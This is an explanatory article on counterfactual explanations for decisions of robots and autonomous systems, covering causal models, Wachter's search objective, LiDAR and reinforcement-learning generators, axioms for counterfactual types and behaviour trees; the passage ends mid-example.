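# Counterfactual Explanations for Decisions of Robots and Other Autonomous Systems

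## What does "what would have changed" ask?

A counterfactual explanation of a decision names a change to the recorded situation that would have led to a different decision. An example is "The robot stopped for a pedestrian; at a lower speed it would have driven on." The explanation is called counterfactual, meaning contrary to fact, because the robot was not actually moving at the lower speed. People often explain their own decisions this way. Researchers in artificial intelligence, law and robotics study how to compute such explanations for machines that decide without human involvement, such as delivery robots, driverless cars, credit-scoring programs and software agents.

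The phrase "what would have changed" covers two questions. The decision question is what would have had to differ for the system to choose otherwise. The outcome question is what would have happened had the system acted otherwise in that episode. Suppose a driverless car brakes hard for a cyclist and a van runs into the back of it. An investigator might ask whether the car would have braked if the cyclist had been two metres further to the right, or if its camera had been clean. These are decision questions. The investigator might also ask the outcome question of whether the car would have hit the cyclist if it had not braked.

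The decision question is usually the easier of the two because it concerns the car's policy, the rule or trained network that maps what the system observes to an action, and the manufacturer has a copy of that. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that one can change the inputs to a computer system and observe the counterfactual output directly, but nobody can do that with the cyclist. Both questions are about a single episode, so the answer has to start from a record of its inputs, internal state, decisions and outcomes.

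### Where the idea came from

The present form of the idea comes from a legal dispute over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) held that it does not, but that people could still get a useful explanation without seeing how the algorithm works inside. Even a toy network in their experiments, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, had 941 weights. In their main example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. More generally, the explanation states that the system returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned p′ if those variables had other values and everything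 else stayed the same. They preferred the smallest change that produces the different result, though finding it is a separate problem. They also cited earlier work by Martens and Provost on which words would have to be removed from a web page before a classifier stopped labelling it "adult". Fernández-Loría and colleagues, including Provost, credit that work with the first causal account of system decisions and complain that later writers, including Wachter and colleagues, took it to apply only to documents.

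The vocabulary for the question comes more from Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*. Drawing on philosophy and psychology, Miller observes that people rarely ask "why P?" and nearly always mean "why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unspoken. P is the fact, what the system did, and Q is the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. The foil determines what counts as a good answer. Suppose a program correctly labels a picture of a crow. Its beak, feathers and wings are all fair reasons for "crow", but they don't explain why the program did not label the bird a magpie, since magpies have them too. That explanation has to mention the missing white plumage. Miller builds on a condition from the philosopher Peter Lipton that an explanation must cite a cause of the fact together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of the foil's not happening.

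Two consequences of Miller's account matter for robots. First, if the foil is something the system could never have done, no difference in the situation explains its absence, and the right answer is that it was not possible. If a person asks why a robot stopped rather than steering round an obstacle, and its program contains no steering manoeuvre, the answer should be only that the program has no such manoeuvre. Second, Miller separates "why P rather than Q?" from "why P now but Q then?", where both P and Q happened. Explaining why a robot stopped at a crossing today but drove through it yesterday requires comparing the records of the two events, not imagining a third.

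### Causal models and the three levels of question

To work out what would have happened, one needs a description of what depends on what. A causal model is such a description. It consists of variables, the functions by which some determine others, and background factors set from outside. In the notation of Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, each variable takes its value from an assignment

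vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the other variables on which it directly depends and uᵢ for the background factors that bear on it. They illustrate this with a game in which somebody rolls two dice and the players see only the sum and the difference. The dice are the background factors. A player who sees a sum of 2 and a difference of 0 knows that both dice show a one. A player who sees only the difference of 0 still has six possible rolls to choose from.

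The meaning of the arrows in the model depends on whose behaviour one is explaining. Miller's example is a program that sorts arthropods by counting legs, eyes and wings. An explanation of the program should treat eight legs as a cause of the output "spider", even though an animal's genes are what make it a spider. Wachter and colleagues make the same point with a person who trusts others because they are Capricorns. Someone with a different birthday would have received a different verdict from that person, whether or not astrology is valid.

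An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and recomputes what depends on it. In the model one strikes out a single function and puts a constant in its place. With that operation available, causal questions fall into three levels, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl first identified and studied systematically:

- **Association** is about what one learns from seeing something. Given that a robot from this fleet has stopped, how likely is it that a pedestrian stood within six metres? In symbols, P(y | x).
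- **Intervention** is about what happens if one does something. If a tester places a pedestrian at 6.5 metres, how likely is a robot to stop? In symbols, P(y | do(x)).
- **Counterfactual** questions look back at a case that has already turned out some way. This robot stopped for a pedestrian at 6.0 metres; would it have stopped had the pedestrian stood at 6.5? In symbols, P(yₓ | x′, y′), where x′ and y′ are what really happened.

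Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never settle questions on a higher one. For example, a million logged stops are not enough by themselves to determine what would have happened in one of them under other conditions. The researchers also note that anyone who has the mechanisms themselves can compute or simulate any causal answer directly. This exception makes counterfactual explanation feasible for machines, because a machine's control program is a mechanism that somebody wrote or trained, although the street around it is not.

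Pearl's procedure for the counterfactual level has three steps.

1. **Abduction.** Infer the hidden background factors of the episode from everything observed in it, including how it ended.
2. **Action.** Intervene: set the variable in question to its imagined value.
3. **Prediction.** Run the altered model forward with the background factors from the first step.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) writes the result as f(a′, x, u), the outcome function evaluated at the new action a′ with the value of u inferred for that individual. This value makes the answer specific to the episode. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) shows that without the action step the procedure gives an association, and without the abduction step it gives an intervention, which is an answer about cases in general. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021),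 a machine learning textbook, defines a counterfactual within a model by the three steps, so the procedure's answer is correct by definition within that model.

"Had it been otherwise" can be read in two ways. Suppose a sensor read 5.2 metres and someone asks what would have followed had it read 6.0. Pearl's procedure overwrites the reading and leaves the pedestrian in place. Another reader might reason backwards that the pedestrian must have stood further away for the sensor to read 6.0. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) treats this as a separate kind of counterfactual. It keeps the laws and lets the background conditions differ from those of the real episode, whereas Pearl's kind holds those conditions fixed and breaks a law to bring the change about. Two people can disagree about a robot because they have different kinds in mind.

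### An invented example: the delivery robot

In this invented example, a delivery robot has a single rule: stop if the measured distance to a pedestrian, in metres, is below 4 + 1.5 × speed, with speed in metres per second. The robot is travelling at 1.2 m/s, so the threshold is 5.8 m. Its sensor measures 5.2 m, and it stops. A nearby fixed camera later puts the true distance at 6.0 m.

This example can be written as a causal model with three functions. The measured distance is the true distance plus a sensor error, the threshold depends on speed, and the decision depends on whether the measured distance is below the threshold. The sensor error is the hidden background factor, and abduction finds it by subtracting the true distance from the measured distance, which gives 5.2 − 6.0 = −0.8 m. Action and prediction then give the remaining rows.

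| Change to the episode | Speed (m/s) | True distance (m) | Error (m) | Measured (m) | Threshold (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the record) | 1.2 | 6.0 | −0.8 | 5.2 | 5.8 | stop |
| Lower speed | 0.8 | 6.0 | −0.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 | drive on |
| Error-free sensor | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | drive on |
| Pedestrian further off, recorded error | 1.2 | 6.5 | −0.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | stop |
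| Pedestrian further off, fresh error of zero | 1.2 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 5.8 | drive on |

The highest speed at which the robot would have driven on is 0.8 m/s, where the distance of 5.2 m is not below the threshold of 5.2 m. At 1.0 m/s the threshold is 5.5 m and the robot still stops, so not every slower speed would have changed the decision. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish necessary reasons from sufficient reasons. A necessary reason is a part of the situation such that any change to it changes the decision. The speed of 1.2 m/s is not a necessary reason, because the robot also stops at 1.0 m/s. A sufficient reason is a replacement that changes the decision, such as 0.8 m/s. Amgoud and Cooper find five distinct types of necessary and sufficient counterfactuals for classifiers (programs that sort inputs into classes), and nearly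 all existing methods belong to one family, which returns sufficient reasons for a single case.

The claim about speed also holds the reading fixed at 5.2 m. The intervention changes only the speed at the instant of the decision, in line with the condition in Wachter and colleagues' definition that all other variables remain constant. People who hear "if it had been going slower" may well picture the robot travelling at 0.8 m/s since it left the depot. That robot would have been somewhere else when the pedestrian appeared, so this is a different question and may have a different answer.

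The robot would also have driven on with an error-free sensor. This stop therefore has two true counterfactual explanations, and we need not choose between them. Wachter and colleagues expected such cases and thought that several explanations, chosen for their relevance to the person, would often serve better than the single closest one. A dispatcher who sets speed limits can use the explanation about speed. A technician needs the one about the sensor, since by the robot's own rule this stop was a false alarm. But the technician's explanation depends on that camera. The robot's log contains only the 5.2 m reading, which a perfect sensor would also have produced for a pedestrian at 5.2 m. Without a second source, the technician can't tell these two cases apart, like the dice player who sees only the difference.

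If the pedestrian had stood at 6.5 m, the sensor, with its recorded error, would have read 5.7 m and the robot would still have stopped. A fresh run that happened to have a sensor error of zero would show the robot driving on. That run answers an intervention question, about what such robots may do when a pedestrian stands at 6.5 m, but it gives the wrong answer about what this robot would have done that afternoon. The essay *What is a counterfactual* explains the difference with a game of chance, in which one has to know whether the changed run gets "the same" die roll or a different one. Replay and re-simulation differ in the same way. Replay means running the system again from its record with the same inputs, state and random draws, except for the stated change. Re-simulation means running a model forward from an earlier moment with freshly drawn chance events.

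Even keeping "the same" error takes an assumption. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on exactly how the model represents noise, and this applies to the robot here. The table treats the error as a fixed 0.8 m, but the sensor may instead read 13 per cent short at every distance (5.2 is about 87 per cent of 6.0). For a pedestrian at 6.65 m, the fixed error gives a reading of 5.85 m and the robot drives on, while the proportional error gives about 5.76 m and it stops. Both versions fit the record perfectly, so one would have to test the sensor to decide between them.

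All of this concerns the robot's decision. Asking whether the robot would have struck the pedestrian if it had driven on is a question about the outcome. Answering it requires a larger model, because the three functions don't describe how pedestrians walk or how quickly the robot can brake, and someone has to justify the parts that are added.

Finally, suppose a passer-by asks the operator why the robot stopped, and the operator replies that the light was red. The light was red, and the answer is plausible, meaning that it convinces the person who hears it. (Fernández-Loría and colleagues use "plausible" for an imagined situation realistic enough to consider.) An answer is faithful if it is true of the process that produced the decision in this episode. This one is not faithful, because the rule has no input for the light. If the light in the model is green instead and the pedestrian stays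 where he was, every number in the first row of the table stays the same. The red light may have brought the pedestrian onto the road, but that would be a fact about why he was there, not about the robot's rule.

The operator's reply is a post-hoc narrative, which is an account of reasons that someone composes after the event without computing it from the process behind the decision or testing it against that process. Language models can produce such accounts fluently on request. A post-hoc narrative can be true. If the operator had said "someone was too close", again without looking anything up, the answer would have been roughly right, but the passer-by could not have known that it was any better than the one about the light.

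## How is the smallest decision-changing input found?

The delivery robot's rule, with its threshold of 4 + 1.5 × speed, is short enough to solve by hand. Nobody can solve a neural network with many thousands of weights that way, but one can search by running the network on one input after another. The most common methods treat the policy as a function f that turns an input x (sensor readings, speed and so on) into an action. Starting from the recorded x, they look for a nearby x′ for which f returns the foil.

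### Wachter's objective

To train a neural network, one adjusts its weights until its outputs on the training examples are close to the correct ones. Wachter and colleagues reverse the roles. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output. The first term is a penalty that is zero when f(x′) equals y′ and grows with the square of the gap between them. The second term is the distance between the changed input and the recorded one. It is needed to pick out the nearest input that produces y′, since the penalty is zero for all such inputs, however remote. Without the penalty, the best answer would be the recorded input itself. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. Maximising over λ amounts to requiring f(x′) to equal y′, since a large enough λ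 makes any remaining gap outweigh the distance.

The researchers start from a random x′ and minimise the sum for a fixed λ. If the output is still too far from y′, they raise λ and minimise again, repeating until the gap is small enough. They use ADAM, a standard algorithm for training networks, and report that any optimiser able to train the network works about as well. The search can end in a local minimum, a point better than those nearby but not the best overall, so they repeat it from several random starts and keep the best result.

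The choice of d decides which change counts as smallest. The delivery robot would have driven on if its speed had been 0.4 m/s lower, or if the measured distance had been 0.6 m greater. Going by the raw numbers, the speed change is smaller. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is how far its values typically lie from their median in the data:

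d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose speeds in the fleet's logs typically deviate by 0.2 m/s and measured distances by 3 m. Dividing each change by its typical deviation gives 2 for the speed change and 0.2 for the distance change, so the answer becomes "if the sensor had measured 5.8 m". Minimising the sum of absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, while minimising the sum of unscaled squared changes tends to change many features slightly. For this robot, the squared version gives a speed of 0.92 m/s together with a reading of 5.38 m, which is correct but awkward to explain.

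Wachter and colleagues tested a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1. They searched for the smallest change that would give a student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search gave one student a race of −1.0. They then ran the search with race fixed at 0 and again at 1 and kept the closer answer, which raised the same student's grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. The distance treated even this jump as small because grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the search on the same network raised the student's grade average to 2.9 and exam score from 18.3 to 34.1.

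Researchers judge such answers by several properties. An answer is valid if the policy returns the foil for the changed input. It is minimal if no smaller change does so, whether size is measured by distance or by the number of altered features. It is feasible if the changed input could occur in reality. A set of answers is diverse if they differ in substance. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Wachter's objective covers only validity and distance, so its answers can be unrealistic.

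### Continuous actions and a faster search

A robot's controller usually returns numbers rather than a yes or no like a bank's loan decision. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, studied a network that docks a ship. Its eight inputs describe the vessel's position and velocity in the harbour, and its five outputs set the force of one thruster at the front and the force and angle of each of two at the back. Almost any change to the input alters the outputs slightly, so someone has to define what counts as a different decision. One option is to name a range, such as "any backward speed". Gjærum and colleagues let the user name an action, then look for a state whose output is as close to it as possible. If the user names none, their objective rewards a large change in output and penalises a large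 change in input, and the balance between the two determines how much the output must change to count as different.

They also wanted answers while the ship was moving, so they fitted a simpler model, called a linear model tree, to the network and searched that instead. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one input, that leads to a leaf. In a linear model tree, each leaf holds a linear function that approximates the network's output within one region of the input space. Finding the best changed input within a single region is a small optimisation problem. The algorithm starts with the recorded state's own leaf and takes the others in order of how many branching points separate them from it. Averaged over 250 states, an answer took 0.036 seconds for the ship, whose tree had 312 leaves, and 0.21 seconds for a simulated pendulum kept upright by a second network, whose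 tree had 220 leaves.

This faster search does not always find the smallest change. Two regions that touch can be far apart in the tree if its first split separates them, and the algorithm then reaches the neighbouring region late. Gjærum and colleagues assume that the tree mostly keeps similar regions together, but acknowledge that closer counterfactuals may exist.

Guaranteeing the smallest change is also computationally hard. Amgoud and Cooper analyse classifiers with yes-or-no features whose formula is fully known. Checking that a proposed change alters the decision takes time proportional to the number of features, but finding the closest such change is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponential time in bad cases. Confirming that a proposed change is the closest is about as hard. Some simpler models, such as decision trees, allow quick answers to certain questions of this kind.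 For a large network, the change reported as smallest is nearly always the smallest the search found, and a smaller one may exist.

### Answers that are true only of the stand-in

A search over a stand-in model can return a counterfactual that is false for the real controller. Suppose an engineer fits a very small decision tree to the delivery robot's log. The tree predicts a stop for anything nearer than 4.8 m when the robot is moving below 1 m/s, and for anything nearer than 5.7 m at higher speeds, including 1 m/s itself. It correctly predicts the recorded stop, where the distance was 5.2 m. It also predicts that the robot would have driven on if its speed had been just under 1 m/s, since 5.2 is above 4.8. But the robot's real threshold at that speed is about 5.5 m, so it would still have stopped.

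Gjærum and colleagues guard against this by using the tree only to find the changed state. They then feed that state to the real network and report the action it returns, so the final statement is true of the network even if the tree is wrong. This check takes one run of the controller, and every method that uses a stand-in should include it.

It doesn't fix the search, though. Our engineer would run the robot's own rule at just under 1 m/s, see it stop, and have to keep looking. How often this happens depends on how well the tree fits the rule. Gjærum and colleagues assume a good fit and give no figure for the error. A closer fit can also make the tree harder for people to read. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an experiment in which Coppens and colleagues trained a tree to imitate a policy that plays a Mario game. Deeper trees scored better but still fell short of the policy, and their decision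 paths were harder to follow.

### Inputs that no sensor could produce

Searching over the controller itself avoids the stand-in problem but can still give a useless answer. The best-known case is in image classifiers, where a barely visible change to a picture can move it into a different class. Researchers who study such attacks find these changes with much the same optimisation, and Wachter and colleagues call the altered pictures counterfactuals by another name. They suspect that these pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that a counterfactual should come from a possible world at least as much as it should be close to the original input.

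The same problem arises with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by laser. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) worked with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Its network receives 180 distances, one for every two degrees around the robot, plus the direction and distance of the goal, and sets the robot's forward and turning speeds. Neighbouring beams often hit the same object, so their readings tend to change together. Remman and Lekkas first tried DiCE, a general-purpose generator of counterfactuals, on a scene with a wall on either side of the robot and the goal straight ahead. They asked what would have made the robot reverse. DiCE returned a scan that looked like noise, and giving more weight to closeness and sparsity did not help. They tested only this one scene and acknowledge that the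 comparison may favour their own method.

The researchers solve this problem by searching over objects instead of LiDAR readings. Six numbers describe each imaginary obstacle's shape (circle or rectangle), position, orientation and size. A genetic algorithm starts with 100 random layouts. For each one, it computes what the LiDAR would measure, feeds those readings to the network and scores the layout by how close the resulting action comes to the desired range. It keeps the best layouts, recombines them, adds random changes and repeats the process for up to 100 generations. Every result is therefore a scene that somebody could build, and the researchers built two from cardboard boxes.

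In the first test, the room was empty and the goal was straight ahead of the robot. The researchers asked for ten scenes that would make the robot reverse, and each of the four they show has an obstacle directly in front of the robot. When they put a box there, the robot began by reversing.

In the second test, a large box already stood in front of the robot, which reversed to the left. The researchers asked what would have made it drive forward, and one answer was to add more obstacles in front. When they placed a small box beside the large one, the robot did start forward. This strange answer probably arose because the algorithm could add obstacles but not remove them. In both tests, it combined the imaginary scan with the real one by taking the shorter distance for each beam, so it could not find the obvious answer that the robot would have gone forward if the box had not been there.

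Remman and Lekkas describe another way of combining the scans, in which an imaginary obstacle can replace a nearer real one, allowing larger departures from the recorded scene. They also set the closeness weight to zero in both tests, so the answers are valid but not necessarily the smallest changes. The two searches took 205.5 and 39.8 seconds, which is fast enough for an engineer reviewing a log afterwards but much too slow for a passer-by.

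A different remedy is to learn what real inputs look like. In *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020) train a generator network to alter camera images so that a robot's unchanged controller produces a chosen output. Training penalises distance from the original image, a wrong output from the controller, and any sign by which a second network can tell the altered image from real ones. Once trained, the generator produces each new counterfactual in a single pass. The last penalty makes realistic images more likely but doesn't guarantee them. When Smith and Ramamoorthy tested a simpler version on photographs of faces, seeking changes that would make a classifier detect sunglasses, the generator mostly added noise around the eyes.

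### Changes that leave connected things behind

An input can be impossible even when each number in it is ordinary. The pendulum's network receives the horizontal and vertical position of the rod's free end, along with its angular velocity. The free end always lies on a circle, so moving it sideways also moves it up or down. A search that favors changing few features will tend to change one coordinate and keep the other, but unless the new position is the mirror image of the old one, the rod would have to change length. Gajcin and Dusparic cite an example without physics from Mahajan and colleagues, in which a loan applicant is advised to get a Master's degree without getting older. Some people of that age probably have the degree, so a check for realistic combinations would accept this advice.

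Gjærum and colleagues tried describing the pendulum by its angle instead of the two coordinates. The angle can change on its own, and every answer from the new tree was physically possible. They expect this to be much harder for the ship, whose inputs depend on one another in more complicated ways. Another option is to keep the original inputs and add the known relationship between them as a constraint, such as requiring the pendulum's free end to stay on the circle. The constraint makes the optimisation harder and rules out some solvers, and this approach only works for relationships that somebody has written down. A more thorough approach is to search over a causal model, in which connected variables change together.

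Sparse explanations, which change only a few inputs, appeal because they are easy to understand, but in a physical system they are also the most likely to omit other changes that would follow. An explanation that names one cause can still be correct if the changed state it describes includes the consequences of that cause. For example, "if the pendulum had leaned further left" names one change, but that change affects two coordinates.

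### States that the system could have reached

For policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), another way to keep the variables consistent is to let the environment, or a simulation of it, produce the changed state.

According to Gajcin and Dusparic, Olson and colleagues built the first counterfactual generator, which they applied to policies that play Atari games. It compresses a screen into a short code, shifts the code until the policy's action changes, and decodes the result into a new screen. This requires access to the policy network's internals. GANterfactual-RL, by Huber and colleagues, needs only a collection of states and the actions taken in them. It groups the states by action and trains a network to translate a state from one group into another, much as image software redraws a photograph in a different style. Gajcin and Dusparic object that both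 methods compare states by their features and ignore how many steps lie between them. For example, a chess position can look almost identical to the current one but be unreachable from it by legal moves.

RACCER searches by taking actions. It favors states that can be reached in few actions, reliably despite chance, and along a path the policy is likely to follow. One version explores a tree of future actions, and RACCER-Advance replaces the tree with an evolutionary search. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for different past actions that would have led to a different decision now.

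Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared the four generators on a simulated bicycle-sharing scheme. The policy sees 38 features of a network of five stations and decides how many bicycles to move from one station to another. The researchers chose 100 states in which the choice of action mattered most. They counted an answer as feasible if no station held or lent more bicycles than its capacity and no shortage reached the capacity. (They call this plausibility.)

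| Generator | Preparation | Time per answer | Features changed | Feasible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 14 to 16 hours | under 1 ms | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | none | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

All four methods produced an answer for 99 per cent of the states. The main trade-off is between time and feasibility. Once trained, GANterfactual-RL produces answers almost instantly, but nearly one in five breaks a station's limits, so someone has to filter out the invalid ones. The RACCER versions find their states inside the simulation, which enforces the limits.

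None of these answers is small, since changing 31 per cent of the 38 features means changing about twelve, and 69 per cent means about 26. The foil was also easy to reach, because the researchers accepted any state in which the policy chose a different action, such as moving six bicycles instead of five. They did not measure whether the answers help the system's users.

The generators also suit somewhat different questions. The tree search and RACCER-Advance search forward from the recorded state, so they show what could still happen to bring about a different decision. Someone who asks why the system acted as it did usually wants to know what would have had to differ beforehand, and of the three versions, only RACCER-Rewind searches for such earlier differences. It requires an environment that can be reset to an earlier state. Gajcin and colleagues had to add a function for this to their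 simulation, but a real street cannot be reset.

A changed decision is also a poor guide to what the robot does afterwards. Remman and Lekkas hoped the TurtleBot3 would crash into two cardboard boxes, but after setting off towards them it edged forwards and backwards, turned right and drove round them. The counterfactual had correctly predicted only the first action. Their network has no memory, so it chooses each action from the current input alone. For a controller with memory, the search would also have to include the recorded internal state. Otherwise, the counterfactual might be wrong even about the first action.

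Gajcin and Dusparic argue that explanations of sequential behaviour should be able to vary the goal as well as the sensor readings. Their example is a driverless taxi that takes a long route because it is collecting a second passenger. "If I had been taking you straight to your destination, I would have used the shorter route" explains this better than any counterfactual about the traffic.

### Why one decision has many valid answers

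Infinitely many combinations of speed and measured distance would have made the delivery robot drive on, and each is a valid answer to the question of what would have changed its decision. A distance function picks one of them, and a different distance function may pick another. With more inputs, there are more ways to change the decision. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering the local minima found from different random starts as a diverse set of answers. They also warn against drawing too much from a single answer. If an answer changes a person's race, then the decision depended on race, but an answer that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

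A large set of counterfactuals can also reveal a pattern. Remman and Lekkas had noticed that their robot often preferred to turn left. For a simulated scene with a box 2.5 m ahead, they generated 100 counterfactuals that would have made it turn right. All 100 placed an obstacle on the left. A single one would have been valid but weak evidence of a general preference.

Valid answers can also differ in what they promise. Amgoud and Cooper's example is a program that decides where to take a friend, given the weather and her favourite activity:

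| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hot** | beach | beach | beach |
| **Mild** | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| **Freezing** | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Suppose it is freezing, the friend likes reading, and the program chooses the cinema. "If she had liked skiing, it would have chosen the mountain" is a valid explanation. But on a mild day the program chooses the cinema for a skier too, so this explanation depends on the other inputs staying the same. "If it had been hot, it would not have chosen the cinema" holds regardless of what she likes to do.

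Amgoud and Cooper capture such differences in nine axioms, which are properties that a method for producing counterfactuals may or may not have. Three are general. Success means that every question gets an answer, Non-Triviality that no answer is empty, and Equivalence that all cases with the same decision get the same answers. Three concern the parts of the recorded case that the decision needed:

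- **Feasibility:** the answer names part of the recorded case. (This has nothing to do with physical possibility.)
- **Coreness:** the answer names only values that every case with this decision shares.
- **Sceptical Validity:** changing exactly the named part always changes the decision, whatever the new values are.

The remaining three concern new values that would have changed the decision:

- **Novelty:** the answer contains only values that the recorded case lacked.
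- **Weak Validity:** putting these values into the recorded case changes the decision.
- **Strong Validity:** every case that contains these values gets a different decision.

Combinations of these axioms define the five kinds of counterfactual.

| Kind | Defining axioms | Example | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, Non-Triviality | Never the beach unless it is hot | no |
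| Sceptical necessary | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | Mild day, climber: not the mountain had it been anything but mild | no |
| Global sufficient | Strong Validity | Never the cinema for a skier on a freezing day | yes |
| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty, Strong Validity | Freezing day, reader: not the cinema had it been hot | no |
| Credulous sufficient | Novelty, Weak Validity | Freezing day, reader: not the cinema had she liked skiing | yes |

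No method can answer every question using only new values and also guarantee that those values change the decision in every case that contains them. A method that answers every question by naming part of the recorded case also cannot guarantee that any change to that part changes the decision. Nearly all existing methods, including Wachter's, belong to the credulous sufficient family. Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better because they are shorter, but they base this on general findings about human reasoning and not on a test of their own.

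Their proofs assume that each feature has a finite number of values, so a robot's speed would first have to be divided into steps. "At 0.8 m/s the robot would have driven on" is then a credulous answer. It is true of the recorded stop, but if an operator slows the whole fleet to 0.8 m/s, robots will still stop for anyone measured at less than 5.2 m away. If the robots' top speed is 2 m/s, the threshold never exceeds 7 m, and "if the sensor had measured 7 m or more" is a sceptical answer that holds at any speed. It requires a much larger change than the 0.6 m that would have been enough that afternoon, so a search for the smallest change will never return it.

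## How can an explanation be derived from the control program and its record?

The searches described so far change a policy's inputs and observe which action results, without examining how the policy works inside. Many robots can be studied in more detail because an engineer wrote their control program as a set of named parts, and the program's structure shows which parts can influence which others. One can turn this structure into a causal model and use it to find what would have changed the result of any step in the program, not just its final action. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) does this for behaviour trees, a popular way of programming robots and computer-game characters.

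### What a behaviour tree is

A behaviour tree is a set of connected nodes that the program visits in a fixed order. At regular intervals, the program sends a signal, called the tick, to the root at the top, and the tick travels down the tree. The leaves at the bottom check conditions or carry out commands. A condition leaf returns Success or Failure. An action leaf returns Success, Failure, or Running if the command is unfinished. A node that the tick has not reached has the status Invalid.

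The nodes above the leaves determine which leaves run. Love and colleagues cover the two basic kinds:

- A **sequence** runs its children from left to right and stops at the first one that does not succeed. It succeeds only if all of them do.
- A **fallback** runs its children from left to right and stops at the first one that does not fail. It fails only if all of them do.

An engineer could write the delivery robot's rule as a fallback with two children. The first is a sequence of the condition "is the measured distance below the threshold?" and the action "stop". The second is the action "drive on". On the afternoon in question, the reading of 5.2 m was below the threshold of 5.8 m, so the condition succeeded and "stop" ran. The sequence therefore succeeded, and the fallback never reached "drive on".

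### From the tree to a causal model

While the robot operates, the method keeps a record that Love and colleagues call an episodic memory. It stores what each node returned when it ran, any action the node chose, and every change to the state variables, which describe the robot and its surroundings. Each time step in the record corresponds to the execution of one node.

Each node of the behaviour tree contributes two variables to the causal model, one for whether it ran and one for what it returned. An action leaf contributes a third, for the action it chose. The rules of behaviour trees determine the links between these variables. A parent's return value depends on what its children returned. The first child runs whenever its parent runs. Each later child runs only if the sibling to its left succeeded (in a sequence) or failed (in a fallback).

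The tree does not specify how its leaves connect to the world, so someone has to declare which state variables each leaf reads, which ones it can change, and which actions it can choose. Someone also has to supply a state model, which describes how the state variables influence one another. For the delivery robot, the state model might specify that the measured distance depends on the true distance and the sensor error.

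State variables can change during a tick, so the causal model has a separate copy of each one for each stage. If a leaf reads a variable and then overwrites it, one link runs from the earlier copy to the leaf's decision, and another runs from the decision to the later copy. Without the copies, the variable would be a cause of itself.

The algorithm finds out what a leaf would have done with different inputs by running the leaf's own code on them, so nobody has to write a formula for the leaf's behavior. This gives the same protection as Gjærum and colleagues' final check, which took the reported action from the real network rather than its stand-in. On a physical robot, someone would have to make sure that these trial runs don't move anything.

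### How the search works

Love and colleagues' main example is a robot that runs memory exercises. It shows a person a sequence of symbols, and the person tries to repeat it. Suppose the person gets it wrong, the robot ends the task, and a caregiver asks why it did that rather than show the sequence again. The answer is that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have shown the sequence again.

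To produce such an answer, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. **Restore the recorded state.** It loads the initial values from the memory and applies the recorded changes in order, up to the moment the question is about. At the end of each tick it carries the latest values over to the start of the next.
2. **Discard what cannot matter.** It keeps only the causal ancestors of the variable in question, meaning the variables from which a chain of links leads to it.
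3. **Intervene.** It sets one of these ancestors to a value that it did not have, regardless of its own causes.
4. **Recompute** everything that depends on the changed variable.
5. **Compare with the foil.** If the variable in question now has the value that the user asked about, the change becomes an explanation.
6. **Try combinations only if necessary.** Once it has tried every single change, it stops if any of them worked. Otherwise it tries pairs, then larger groups, up to a set limit.

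These steps correspond to Pearl's procedure of abduction, action and prediction. Abduction is trivial here because the memory contains every variable in the model and the functions are deterministic, so the algorithm only has to read the values from memory, not infer them.

A variable such as frustration can take any value between 0 and 1, so the search tries values in steps, and the accuracy of the answer depends on the step size. With steps of 0.1, the caregiver would hear "0.7 or lower" even if the program's real threshold were 0.75.

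### A small tree, worked through

Love and colleagues also give a toy example with the same shape as the delivery robot's tree. A condition, L0, and an action, L1, form a sequence. If the sequence fails, the fallback moves on to a second action, L2. The state has four true-or-false variables, a, b, c and d. In the state model, c is true when a and b are both true, and d is true when b is false. L0 succeeds if a is true. L1 reads a and c, L2 reads d, and both actions can change b.

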